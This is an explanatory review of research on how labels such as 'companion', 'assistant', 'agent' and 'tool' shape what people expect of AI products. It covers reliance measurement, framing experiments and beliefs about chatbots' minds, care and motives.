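# How product labels such as "companion", "assistant" and "agent" shape what users expect of AI systems

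## The labels, and how their effects are measured

Companies sell conversational AI under a few labels, including "companion", "assistant", "copilot", "agent", "teammate", "employee" and "tool". Most of these products run on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. A few firms build the strongest models and rent them out, so products with different labels can use the same model. The label may still suggest to buyers that the system cares, is competent or will take responsibility for its mistakes, and people may act on that impression.

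A category label is the word for the kind of thing a product is, such as "companion" or "agent". Framing is a broader term for any description that presents a system as a certain kind of thing, from a single word to a video.

### The words in use

- Tool: an instrument that a person operates, and whose output counts as that person's work. The writing aid Grammarly is an example. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, list its slogan about faster and clearer writing among public presentations of AI as a tool.
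- Assistant: a helper that carries out requests. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, use the word for ChatGPT.
- Copilot: a helper that works beside a person who keeps the controls. Microsoft turned this one into a brand name.
- Agent: a system able to take actions toward a goal, not only to answer. Podium, a software firm that serves local businesses, sells agents that reply to enquiries and book appointments, as OpenAI's *How Podium is arming 10,000+ SMBs with AI agents* (2025) describes.
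- Teammate: an agent in the role of a member of a working group. Asana, which makes software for managing projects, sells "AI Teammates" that plan launches or write campaign briefs. They run on Anthropic's Claude models, as Asana's product chief explains in Anthropic's *Q&A*.
- Employee: an agent with a job. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, define an AI employee as an agent to which an organization has given a standing role, for example with set tasks or some authority to act. They add that the technology is often the same as that of other agents. A current case, at least in the press, is Claude Tag, which works inside the office messaging service Slack and which appears in the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026).
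- Companion: a partner in a continuing relationship. Tolan, an app in which people talk aloud with an animated character, calls itself one, according to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026).

The labels overlap. Asana also calls its Teammates "agents", and Nolan's headline describes Claude Tag as both a tool and an employee. In the survey by Wiles and colleagues of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 31% said their leadership positions AI as employees or teammates.

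OpenAI's model GPT-5.1 powers products with different labels, including Podium's agent, Jerry, and Tolan's companions. OpenAI also describes Jerry itself in several ways. In its account of Podium, it calls Jerry an agent, says businesses embraced it as a teammate and not a tool, and quotes a Podium engineer who compares instructing it to "managing an employee".

Products built on the same model can still differ in more than their labels. Before each reply, Tolan's software assembles fresh material for the model, including a character description, stored memories and guidance on tone. Podium's software supplies sales and service playbooks instead. Someone who finds a Tolan warmer than Jerry may therefore be responding to this material as well as to the label.

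### Label, brand, disclosure, behaviour

Users encounter a product's category label, its brand name, the disclosure that it is AI, and its behaviour together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to another.

Microsoft's Copilot shows that a product's label can change while its brand stays the same. Microsoft introduced it in 2023 as an "AI-powered assistant", according to Campus Technology's *Copilot Updates Aim to Make AI More Personal* (2025). Two years later, Microsoft's *Your AI Companion* (2025) presented it as "an AI companion for everyone". But the product also changed, including new memory features, so users' later behavior can't show the effect of the label alone.

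Disclosure is a plain statement that the user is dealing with a machine. Podium's business clients know that they bought an AI agent, but some of their customers evidently knew it only by its name, Jerry. OpenAI reports that people have walked into stores and asked for Jerry, assuming they had talked to a person.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure alone. Their 2,610 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. Compared with no banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measure. Most participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI, so the result may not apply to Jerry's callers. Unlike a category label, the banner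 also didn't indicate whether the chatbot was a helper or a friend.

Behaviour is what the system does, including what it remembers, how it talks and how often it is right. A company can change a product's label without changing any of this. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes companions from assistants by behaviour: a companion remembers earlier conversations and raises subjects unprompted, while an assistant answers and the session ends. Two American statutes on companion chatbots also define them mainly by function.

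### Counting reliance

Many of the worries about labels are that people will rely on a system too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance and adopts an earlier definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Calibrated reliance, which is the same idea, means accepting output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output.

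An invented example shows how to count the errors. A system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 95 of the answers and rejects 5. It is tempting to subtract 80 from 95 and report 15 errors, but the totals do not settle the number. If all 5 rejected answers were wrong, the user accepted the other 15 wrong ones, and 15 is correct. If all 5 were right, the user accepted every one of the 20 wrong answers and threw away 5 good ones, which makes 25 errors. In general, a user who rejects *u* right answers has accepted 15 + *u* wrong ones. To find *u*, somebody has to go through the answers one at a time. Suppose it turns out to be 2:

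| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 78 | 2 (underreliance) | 80 |
| System wrong | 17 (overreliance) | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The user accepted 17 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 85%, and rejected 2 of the 80 right ones, an underreliance rate of 2.5%. Accepting fewer answers would not by itself prevent these errors. A user who accepted 80 answers at random would have an acceptance rate equal to the system's accuracy, but would on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones.

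Another difficulty is that the user might have made the same mistakes alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the user's first answer already agrees with the advice. Researchers therefore use the judge-advisor framework, a design from the study of human advice that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces back to long before work on AI. Participants usually answer, see the advice and then answer again. Those who switch from a right answer to the system's wrong one have overrelied, while those who keep a wrong answer despite right advice have underrelied.

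If the user in the example had already given the system's wrong answer in 9 of those 17 cases, the advice misled them in only 8. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used a procedure with two or more steps, but the experiments did not all calculate overreliance the same way. Ten used the method in the table above, ten took the user's first answer into account, and two used another method. Overreliance percentages from different experiments may therefore not be comparable.

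These measures suit answers better than actions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) argues that when an agent sends an email or modifies a file, the user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the output is correct. The table has no cell for actions that are carried out correctly but unwanted, such as an error-free email that nobody wanted to send.

### Holding the output constant

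Wiles and colleagues point out that organizations choose their AI systems and the descriptions of them together. Comparing companion users with assistant users in ordinary life could not separate the effects of the label, the product and the kind of person who chooses it. An experiment can isolate the label's effect by showing everyone the same outputs, randomly assigning people to different descriptions of where the outputs came from, and comparing the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and the outputs are identical, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the description.

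Wiles and colleagues gave managers five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. The third group was needed to distinguish reactions to AI employees from reactions to employees in general. The analysis covers 813 managers.

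Researchers have less control over an experiment when participants talk to a live system. Ibrahim and colleagues held the model and its instructions fixed, but each participant discussed a different quarrel and so got different replies. In a live test of labels, people who believe they are talking to a companion might also write more personally and get more personal replies. That would be a real but indirect effect of the label, and an experiment with fixed outputs cannot detect it.

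### From one word to a five-minute video

Experimenters have varied a good deal more than labels, and the strength of the framing matters when reading their results.

The weakest form of framing changes a single word. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked 397 people the same questions about one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "robot" and "decision support system". They then had 622 people read a short story in which a system, described by one of six terms, assigned work to an employee or evaluated his performance. For comparison, some readers got a human manager instead. Changing only the term shifted ratings, including perceived complexity and trust. Of the studies covered here, this one best isolates the effect of a label, but its ten terms are all names for technology and don't include "companion", "teammate"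 or "agent".

A descriptive phrase or persona conveys more than a one-word label. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), each participant encountered an AI collaborator described as a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". The descriptions were chosen so that each combined high or low warmth with high or low competence, the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. Because "assistant" appears only with "trained" and "professional", the experiment cannot isolate the word's effect.

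A written scenario, like the one in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, is stronger still. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool. Those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined as a direct report six months earlier, appeared on the organizational chart and handled its tasks like their other team members. A difference between the groups could come from the word "employee", the name, the chart or the six months of service. Managers might well check a colleague of six months less closely than a new tool, whatever the label.

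Video is the strongest form of framing. Chen and colleagues showed people one of three films, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no film. According to the companion script, talking to a model is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and models are "social and intelligent beings". The companion film shows the model as a robot, while the other two show it as a box labelled "LLM".

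In the first of Chen and colleagues' two studies, with 470 people, the companion film raised mind attribution, the extent to which people credit a system with capacities such as intentions or memory. The average was 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 in the other groups. That difference does not measure the effect of printing "companion" on a package, because the script contains explicit claims that the word only hints at. To check whether viewers were merely repeating the film, Chen and colleagues excluded the five of the questionnaire's 40 capacities that had come up in it, and the effect remained. So viewers drew inferences of their own, but from a whole script. They also had to stay on each page for the length of the clip and write down something they had learned, which is more attention than most packaging gets.

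A buyer sees the label in passing, next to a brand and a price, from a company with something to sell, which suggests a smaller effect than Chen and colleagues found. But the buyer may see it again every day for a year, and they measured only the immediate effect of one viewing.

### Attitude and behaviour

An attitude is what a person thinks or feels about a system, and researchers measure it by asking. Behaviour is what the person does, such as accepting an answer or catching an error. Wiles and colleagues measured both. They scored the errors that managers flagged and asked the managers to divide 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system.

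People's opinion of an AI system can diverge widely from how much they use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Convenience drives use whether or not users think highly of the system.

Framing experiments show a similar gap. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people rated their trust in the output of language models at 4.77 out of 7 after the tool film and 4.31 after the companion film. In the second study, nine months later, 604 new participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, with no significant difference between films. The trust ratings and the quiz answers come from different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Agreement is also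 a crude measure, because half of Theta's answers were wrong and participants agreed with the wrong ones somewhat more often than with the right ones (80% against 71%).

Ibrahim and colleagues measured both trust in a chatbot and attitudes to a quarrel in the same participants. Banners warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong slightly lowered trust ratings, but did not reliably change how far participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. These attitudes were also measured by questionnaire. They concern the quarrel rather than the chatbot and are closer to behaviour than a trust score, but they do not show whether participants actually apologised.

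For a tool or an agent, users' behaviour is a better guide to harm than their attitudes, because a manager's low opinion of a system doesn't prevent harm if the manager still lets its errors through. With companions, the attitude can matter in itself. A person's belief that a program cares about them is important even if they never accept a wrong answer from it.

Behaviour in an experiment also depends on whether participants learn the correct answers. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. A label experiment without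 feedback therefore measures how people behave when they have little to go on except the output and the description.

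## How a name sets expectations

People who have never used a product have to guess what it will be like, and its name is one of their first clues. Someone who downloads a "travel assistant" starts from what they know about human assistants. The label reminds the user of a familiar category, and they expect the product to be about as warm and as competent as that category usually is. They act on that expectation when they use the product, and afterwards they judge the experience against it.

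### From a word to a way of behaving

Software designers have long relied on familiar categories. The "desktop" and the "trash can" helped people understand personal computers by comparing them to an office. *Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (2024) cites Paul Heckel's *Elements of Friendly Software Design* for the idea that such metaphors help users build a mental model, a working idea of what the system does. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues give an example in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. People expect an administrative assistant to know their calendar but not recipes, and they will assume the same of a bot with that title.

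Users can also draw conclusions that the company never stated. *Imposing AI* (2025) lists product names that evoke workplace roles, such as Microsoft's Copilot, Paint's Cocreator and Google Chat's Analyst, and argues that the assistant metaphor suggests output as good as a person's. It adds that an assistant needs a proper briefing, so responsibility for a poor result falls on the user who wrote the request.

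These expectations vary mainly in warmth and competence. Warmth covers good nature and sincerity, while competence covers intelligence, skill and responsibility, and a category can have one without the other. Khadpe and colleagues collected 50 ratings of each of their metaphors on five-point scales. "Shrewd travel executive" and "recent graduate" scored almost the same for competence (3.40 and 3.42), but the executive scored only 2.22 for warmth and the graduate 3.21. *From tools to thieves* (2025) scored the public's own metaphors for AI on the same two dimensions, using a computer to measure how close each one is in meaning to words that people associate with warmth and with competence.

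Expectations can affect how people use a product. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people work with one of six language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, oversold it as a stronger one or undersold it as a weaker one. One task was to invent funny phrases for sets of initials. The oversold group sent more and shorter messages than the undersold group, and mostly gave orders. The undersold group collaborated more and handed in phrases that drew less on the model's wording.

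Part of this difference may come from how capable the models were. Nobody can oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in its family and two thirds of the undersold group had the strongest. Someone whose model keeps failing would probably also give repeated short orders. The other two tasks showed little or no such pattern.

### Assimilation and contrast

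Psychologists have two competing accounts of the last step, in which the user judges the experience. Under assimilation, people judge an experience as closer to what they expected than it was. Khadpe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who read a positive review of a system before trying it rated it higher than people who read a negative one. Under contrast, people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected, so high expectations lower the rating. For example, users of Amazon's Alexa discovered its hidden jokes, began to expect more of it, and were then disappointed by its limits.

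A simple formula covers both accounts. It is an illustration, and nobody has established it as a law:

rating = *x* + *k*(*e* − *x*)

Here *x* is the quality the user experienced, *e* is the quality the user expected, and *k* is the pull of the expectation on the rating. Suppose the experience deserves a 6 out of 10. One user expected a 9 and another a 4. With *k* = 0.3, the first user's rating is 6 + 0.3 × (9 − 6) = 6.9. The other ratings follow in the same way:

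| | Expected 9 | Expected 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation (*k* = 0.3) | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Contrast (*k* = −0.3) | 5.1 | 6.6 |

If *k* is 0, both users give a 6, and if *k* is 1, they simply repeat what they expected.

To tell assimilation from contrast, a researcher has to compare the final ratings of people who had different expectations. The effect is assimilation if the people with higher expectations still give the higher rating, and contrast if they now give the lower one. Disappointment alone doesn't show which it is, because the user who expected a 9 ends up below 9 in both rows, just as the user who expected a 4 ends up above 4. The difference between the final ratings is also *k* times the difference between the expectations (1.5 is 0.3 × 5), so a researcher can estimate *k* without knowing *x*, provided that both groups had the same experience.

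### The toddler and the travel executive

To give every participant the same experience, Khadpe and colleagues had five customer-support workers type the replies of what participants thought was an AI travel agent. The researchers wanted the agent to perform well enough that their results would still hold as AI improved. The workers did not know which metaphor a participant had read, kept their replies emotionally neutral, and could offer only the flights and hotels in a fixed database.

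The first two studies had 260 participants in all. In the first, 140 people planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. They read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, a teenager, an executive or a trained professional, or they read no metaphor at all. They rated the agent on five-point scales before and after the chat. For competence, the order reversed:

| Average rating | Low-competence metaphors | High-competence metaphors |
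|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

These results show a contrast effect. Before using the agent, the high-competence group expected its usability to be 0.69 higher than the low-competence group did, but afterwards they rated it 0.44 lower than that group, which makes *k* about −0.6 in the formula. The table does not show people punishing an agent for falling short of its description, because even the high-competence group found it more usable than they had expected. Their ratings exceeded their expectations by less than the other group's did. People who read no metaphor had expected a usability of 2.99, nearly as high as the high-competence group, so the professional titles hardly raised expectations, while the toddler and teenager metaphors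 lowered them.

Warm metaphors led people to expect more warmth (3.53 against 2.71), but after the chat the gap had shrunk to 0.14, small enough to be chance. People who had read a warm metaphor still wrote more (101 words against 82), chatted for about four minutes longer and were more willing to cooperate with the agent (4.23 against 3.85), but they were not significantly more inclined to keep using it. Khadpe and colleagues call these results partial support for assimilation.

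The second study, with 120 new people, added "middle schooler", "young student" and "recent graduate" between "toddler" and "trained professional". Intention to keep using the agent was 4.42 for "toddler", 3.55 for "young student", 3.45 for "recent graduate" and 3.35 for "trained professional". Only the toddler's advantage was statistically significant. A group that read no metaphor judged the agent to be about as competent as a recent graduate, so "trained professional" slightly overstated its competence. But it scored only 0.10 points below "recent graduate", a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that very low expectations help a product is therefore stronger than the evidence that high ones hurt it.

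In the third study, another 80 people read one of the four original metaphors and, without chatting with the system, rated how likely they were to try it and use it long term. The average was 2.95 for the high-competence metaphors and 1.50 for the low-competence ones. Warmth had a smaller positive effect (2.48 against 1.96). The trained professional, both warm and competent, scored highest at 3.35, while the toddler scored 1.63. The metaphor that pleased users most after the chat would have put most of them off beforehand, so sellers have a motive to promise competence regardless of how users react later. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that a designer might attract people with a professional title and then have the system introduce itself as a trainee.

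Khadpe and colleagues also had people rate the descriptions of five real chatbots. All five suggested high competence, between that of a recent graduate and that of a trained professional. The descriptions varied more in warmth. Replika, billed as "The AI companion who cares", came across as warm and kept its users. Microsoft's Tay, with its "zero chill", came across as cold, and Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours because it attracted trolls. Microsoft's Xiaoice, built on similar technology but presented as an "empathetic ear", stayed popular. Because the products differed in many other ways, this comparison can't show that the descriptions caused these outcomes, and the researchers warn against that conclusion.

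### Later tests

The travel experiment dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Its participants had little reason to expect fluent conversation from a machine, and 13 were excluded because they guessed that a human was typing. Users who talk to capable models every day may bring firmer expectations, which a metaphor would shift less. There appears to be no direct replication with a current model, but several later experiments test parts of the process.

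The closest study, by Morabito and colleagues, suggests the opposite for competence. Before use, the oversold group rated its models' intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. After three tasks, the first group's ratings had fallen and the second group's had risen, but a gap remained, which indicates assimilation with *k* between 0 and 1. The oversold group also had the weaker models, which should have pulled its ratings below the other group's, so the effect of expectation may be larger than the final gap.

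The two experiments' results might differ because one description was much further from reality than the other. A bot described as a "toddler" surprises people when it talks like a competent adult, while GPT-4 presented as GPT-5 is close enough to its description for people to see what they expected. Most product labels are also plausible, so assimilation seems the better guess for them, but neither experiment compared labels such as "agent" and "companion".

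Sometimes expectations rise but the final rating does not change. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students used the same ordinary computer mouse three times: once without any claims, once with supposed predictive AI, and once with a fake sensor that supposedly read the body's signals to steer the cursor. The students expected to do better with either kind of AI, but their speed, accuracy and later ratings of usability and workload did not differ. In the formula, *k* is about zero here, although a study of 28 people could have missed a small effect. A mouse also gives its user immediate evidence of how well it works, while an adviser or a companion gives much less.

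A description can also fail to change what people expect in the first place. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) found that usability ratings were the same whether people had read a positive or a negative description of an AI system. As the participant quoted in the title suggests, some people expect AI to help regardless of what they read about it, so this result alone does not show that expectations have no effect.

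Two other experiments tested more than a single human role. In *Great Chain of Agents* (2022), Jung, Qiu and colleagues presented a chatbot to 341 online workers through one of six metaphors, drawn from a traditional ranking that runs from God through humans, animals and plants down to objects. Presenting it as a book made the work less mentally demanding but also reduced the workers' motivation, so the best metaphor depends on what the designer wants. In *Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (2025), 91 people compared a voice interface that changed its persona to suit the context with one that stayed an assistant. They found the changing one more likeable and enjoyable and were more inclined to adopt it. Its conversational style also changed, so these results can't be attributed to the metaphor alone.

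### Agency and experience

Warmth and competence describe someone's character and ability. To describe what kind of mind something seems to have, psychologists often use two other dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to plan, decide and control oneself. Experience here means the capacity to sense and feel, for example to be in pain or afraid. Most people see a toddler as having a lot of experience but little agency. The distinction matters morally because people hold a being responsible for what it chooses and worry about harming it if it can feel. Some researchers split agency into thinking and planning. Experience usually accounts for most of the variation in how much mind people see in different beings.

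The labels "agent" and "companion" seem to suggest agency and experience, respectively. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, studied two closely related ideas, autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). In four experiments, 2,702 Americans read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and looks things up. Some read seven statements describing Corion as autonomous, and a short example in which a breeze cools the room and Corion switches itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content for a long time. Others read matching statements that denied these capacities. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience,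 and the last two used all four combinations.

Across all four experiments and seven measures, describing Corion as sentient changed reactions by an average of 0.90 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 for describing it as autonomous. Two of the measures were how sentient and how autonomous Corion seemed, which the descriptions largely determined, but sentience still had the larger effect when Pauketat and colleagues excluded them.

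The averages combine very large effects with small ones. In the first two experiments, the descriptions shifted how much mind people saw in Corion by 1.47 standard deviations for autonomy and 2.14 for sentience. Attitudes to AI in general, such as whether it deserves fair treatment or may do harm, moved by less than half a standard deviation. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three. Neither description had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI.

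Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people associate AI agents with autonomy and AI companions with sentience. If so, calling a product a "companion" should lead people to see more of a mind in it, while calling it an "agent" should make it seem more threatening. This is an inference, since Corion was an "assistant" in every version and nobody tested the other two words. A single word is also a far weaker cue than seven explicit statements, and the participants never used Corion, so they had no experience to compare with the description. Chen and colleagues' companion film also raised mind attribution, which fits the inference.

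The experiments suggest that a label implying either autonomy or sentience may lead people to assume the other as well. In the first experiment, participants read nothing about whether Corion could feel, but those who read that it was autonomous credited it with much more feeling, by 1.30 standard deviations. In the second, describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by 1.64 standard deviations. These effects were far smaller in the last two experiments, where the text stated whether Corion had each capacity. Product labels seldom come with such statements, so buyers may assume that an "agent" has some feelings or that a "companion" has a will of its own, even when the product isn't advertised that way.

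## Care: what "companion" and "friend" suggest

A buyer can understand Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares", in three ways. It may mean that the program has feelings, including some for its user. It may mean that the program acts in the user's interest, as a good accountant does whether or not she likes the client. Or it may mean only that people feel cared for when they use the program.

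Users can feel cared for by a chatbot without believing that it has feelings or good intentions, so the feeling doesn't require a false belief. Someone who is sure that a chatbot feels nothing, and that its maker mainly wants subscriptions, may still be less lonely after an evening with it. Someone else may think the chatbot has feelings and find that unsettling. Users who believe in a program's feelings may hesitate to delete it, while those who believe in its good intentions may follow its advice or tell it secrets.

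### Belief in feelings

The most thorough evidence on whether people believe AI systems have feelings comes from Chen and colleagues' studies, which used films presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. For the first study, in November 2024, they recruited Americans with no background in computing and little knowledge of AI. To see which kinds of capacity the companion film affected, they sorted the 40 capacities in their questionnaire into three groups using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds questions people tend to answer alike.

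| Average rating out of 7 | Companion film | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion film raised viewers' emotional and cognitive ratings of language models by the same amount, 0.53 points. Viewers thought the models had more of a mind in general, not just more feelings, but they did not think the models had more of a body.

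Even the raised emotional rating averaged only 2.15, so most viewers of the companion film evidently did not conclude that ChatGPT has a rich emotional life. But that average could mean that nearly everyone answered 2, or that four in five answered 1 and the rest almost 7. The second pattern would be more worrying, because the harm from believing in a program's feelings probably falls on the people who believe in them strongly.

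People who saw the machine or tool films gave ratings no lower than those of people who saw no film. If labels work the same way, a company that calls its product a tool instead of a companion would remove one source of the belief that the product has a mind, but would not correct the belief people already have.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test in August 2025 with new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion film again raised the ratings, and the researchers found no sign that its effect had changed in nine months. Across all groups, ratings of cognitive capacities were lower than before (5.22 against 5.58), while emotional ratings barely changed (2.19 against 2.14). Growing familiarity with AI may explain the drop, but the researchers had also changed their recruitment, selecting people by how often they used language models instead of how much they knew about AI.

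The five "emotional" capacities in this second study were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. None is an emotion in the ordinary sense. They belong to the emotional group because people answered questions about them much as they answered questions about emotions. The replication therefore confirms that the film leads people to attribute more of a mind to language models, but it is weaker evidence that people come to believe these models have feelings such as affection.

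Some participants took a quiz with help from Theta, the fictitious model whose answers were often wrong or contradictory, before they rated the capacities. Among viewers of the companion film, those who had used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The same was true among viewers of the tool film (4.79 against 5.33). Emotional ratings did not change detectably. That makes sense, since a muddled answer is evidence against a model's intelligence but doesn't show whether it has feelings. The difference in cognitive ratings was not significant across all four groups together, so it needs another test. If it holds up, ordinary use might correct people's inflated idea of a companion's intelligence without changing what they believe about its inner life.

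In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had each of them chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on Replika. Both versions of the introduction called Jackie a companion, but they differed on whether Jackie had a mind. One attributed Jackie's warm personality to a "deep mind and emotion", while the other described software that simulates social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it".

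Participants then rated how well Jackie could serve as a companion, on one scale for bonding (feeling in tune with each other) and one for fulfilment (feeling inspired or improved). Describing Jackie as having a mind raised the bonding score but not the fulfilment score. Both scores were low, at 2.55 and 3.29 out of 7 across the two groups, although everyone had read that Jackie was a companion, so the word alone did not persuade people.

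The experiment is too small to provide strong evidence. The difference in bonding only just reached statistical significance, and at the end the groups did not differ reliably in whether they described Jackie as a warm entity or as a program, so participants may not have absorbed the descriptions they were given. Only two participants regularly used an AI companion. People who seek one out may well be more inclined to believe it has a mind, and Banks and Li found that participants who attributed feelings to AI before the chat gave Jackie higher bonding scores.

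### Belief in good intentions

A chatbot's motives are separate from its feelings. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) tested the effect of describing those motives to people beforehand. They asked 310 people to try a chatbot for mental-health support and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. One group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it was manipulative. The third group was warned that the program would act nice merely to sell a service, according to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What*.

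About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. They all used the same program, but their ratings depended on what they had read, as the figures from Pataranutaporn and colleagues show:

| Average rating out of 7 | Caring | No motives | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| The agent is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
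| It gave effective mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| I felt a personal connection | 4.00 | 3.04 | 3.08 |

Describing the chatbot as caring also improved people's opinion of its advice by almost a full point. It gave them a stronger sense of connection too, so the experiment measured feeling cared for as well as belief in good intentions. It did not measure whether people thought the chatbot had feelings, since "empathetic" could refer to feelings or just to a kind manner.

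People accepted the flattering description more readily than the unflattering one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants told that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it was manipulative. A pleasant conversation was no evidence against the warning, because a program that acts nice to make a sale would also be pleasant, but participants seem to have given the chatbot the benefit of the doubt. This suggests sellers will find it easier to convince users that a chatbot cares than critics will to convince them that it doesn't.

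Pattie Maes, the senior researcher on the project, told MIT News that even the name people give an AI system can have an enormous impact. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its participants read an explicit statement about the AI's motives, whereas a name such as "companion" only implies them.

### The feedback loop

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also proposed that a description can change the chatbot's replies and so become partly true, even though nobody has altered the program. A language model builds each reply on the conversation so far. A user who believes the model is caring may write in a friendlier tone, which makes a friendly reply more likely, and a friendly reply confirms the user's belief. A suspicious user may write curtly, get a cooler reply and become more suspicious.

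To look for this loop, the researchers used two programs to score how positive or negative each message was, and checked whether the scores rose or fell during the conversation. They grouped the conversations by the motive that participants afterwards attributed to the chatbot. In conversations where participants saw manipulation, both the user's and the chatbot's messages became more negative. On one program's scale from −1 to 1, the user's score fell by 0.0019 per message and the chatbot's by 0.0017, or roughly 0.08 and 0.07 over 40 messages.

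The evidence is weaker for an upward spiral than for a downward one, although press accounts describe the two as equally well established. When participants saw the chatbot as caring, its replies became slightly more positive by one program's measure (0.0007 per message), and the other program's result fell just short of significance. A self-reinforcing loop would also require the users' own messages to become more positive. They did not by either measure, though they may have been friendly from the start.

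Cause and effect could also be reversed. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, but not the opinions that participants formed. Someone whose conversation went badly for another reason could have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative, which would produce the same downward trend without any loop.

The other participants talked to ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that replies by fixed rules. With ELIZA, the descriptions did not significantly change ratings of empathy, trust or connection, and the tone of the conversation did not drift in either direction among people who saw the program as caring or manipulative. Scientific American takes this as a sign that more complex AI reflects its user more closely. ELIZA's rules do prevent it from picking up a user's tone the way a language model can.

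But ELIZA was also bad at the job. Its users strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense (more than 6 out of 7 in every group), and even those who had read that it was caring rated its empathy at 1.96. A description may only affect users if the system's performance is believable. By either explanation, the effect should be stronger with today's models than with GPT-3, since they are far better at matching a tone and at seeming to understand, though we can't tell from the comparison with ELIZA how much stronger.

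### Trusting a friend's answers

People can believe that a chatbot means well without believing that it is accurate. In Chen and colleagues' study, viewers of the tool film trusted language models' output more than viewers of the companion film did. The other two groups fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool film raised trust, the companion film lowered it, or both. Viewers of the tool film were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who saw no film were (5.39 against 4.70).

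The result may have little to do with companionship, because the scripts differed in other ways. The tool film gave practical tips for getting good answers and ended on how to obtain "reliable information". The companion film gave no such tips and ended on the importance of knowing "when we can trust them". Hearing that line last might well have made viewers more cautious when asked about trust.

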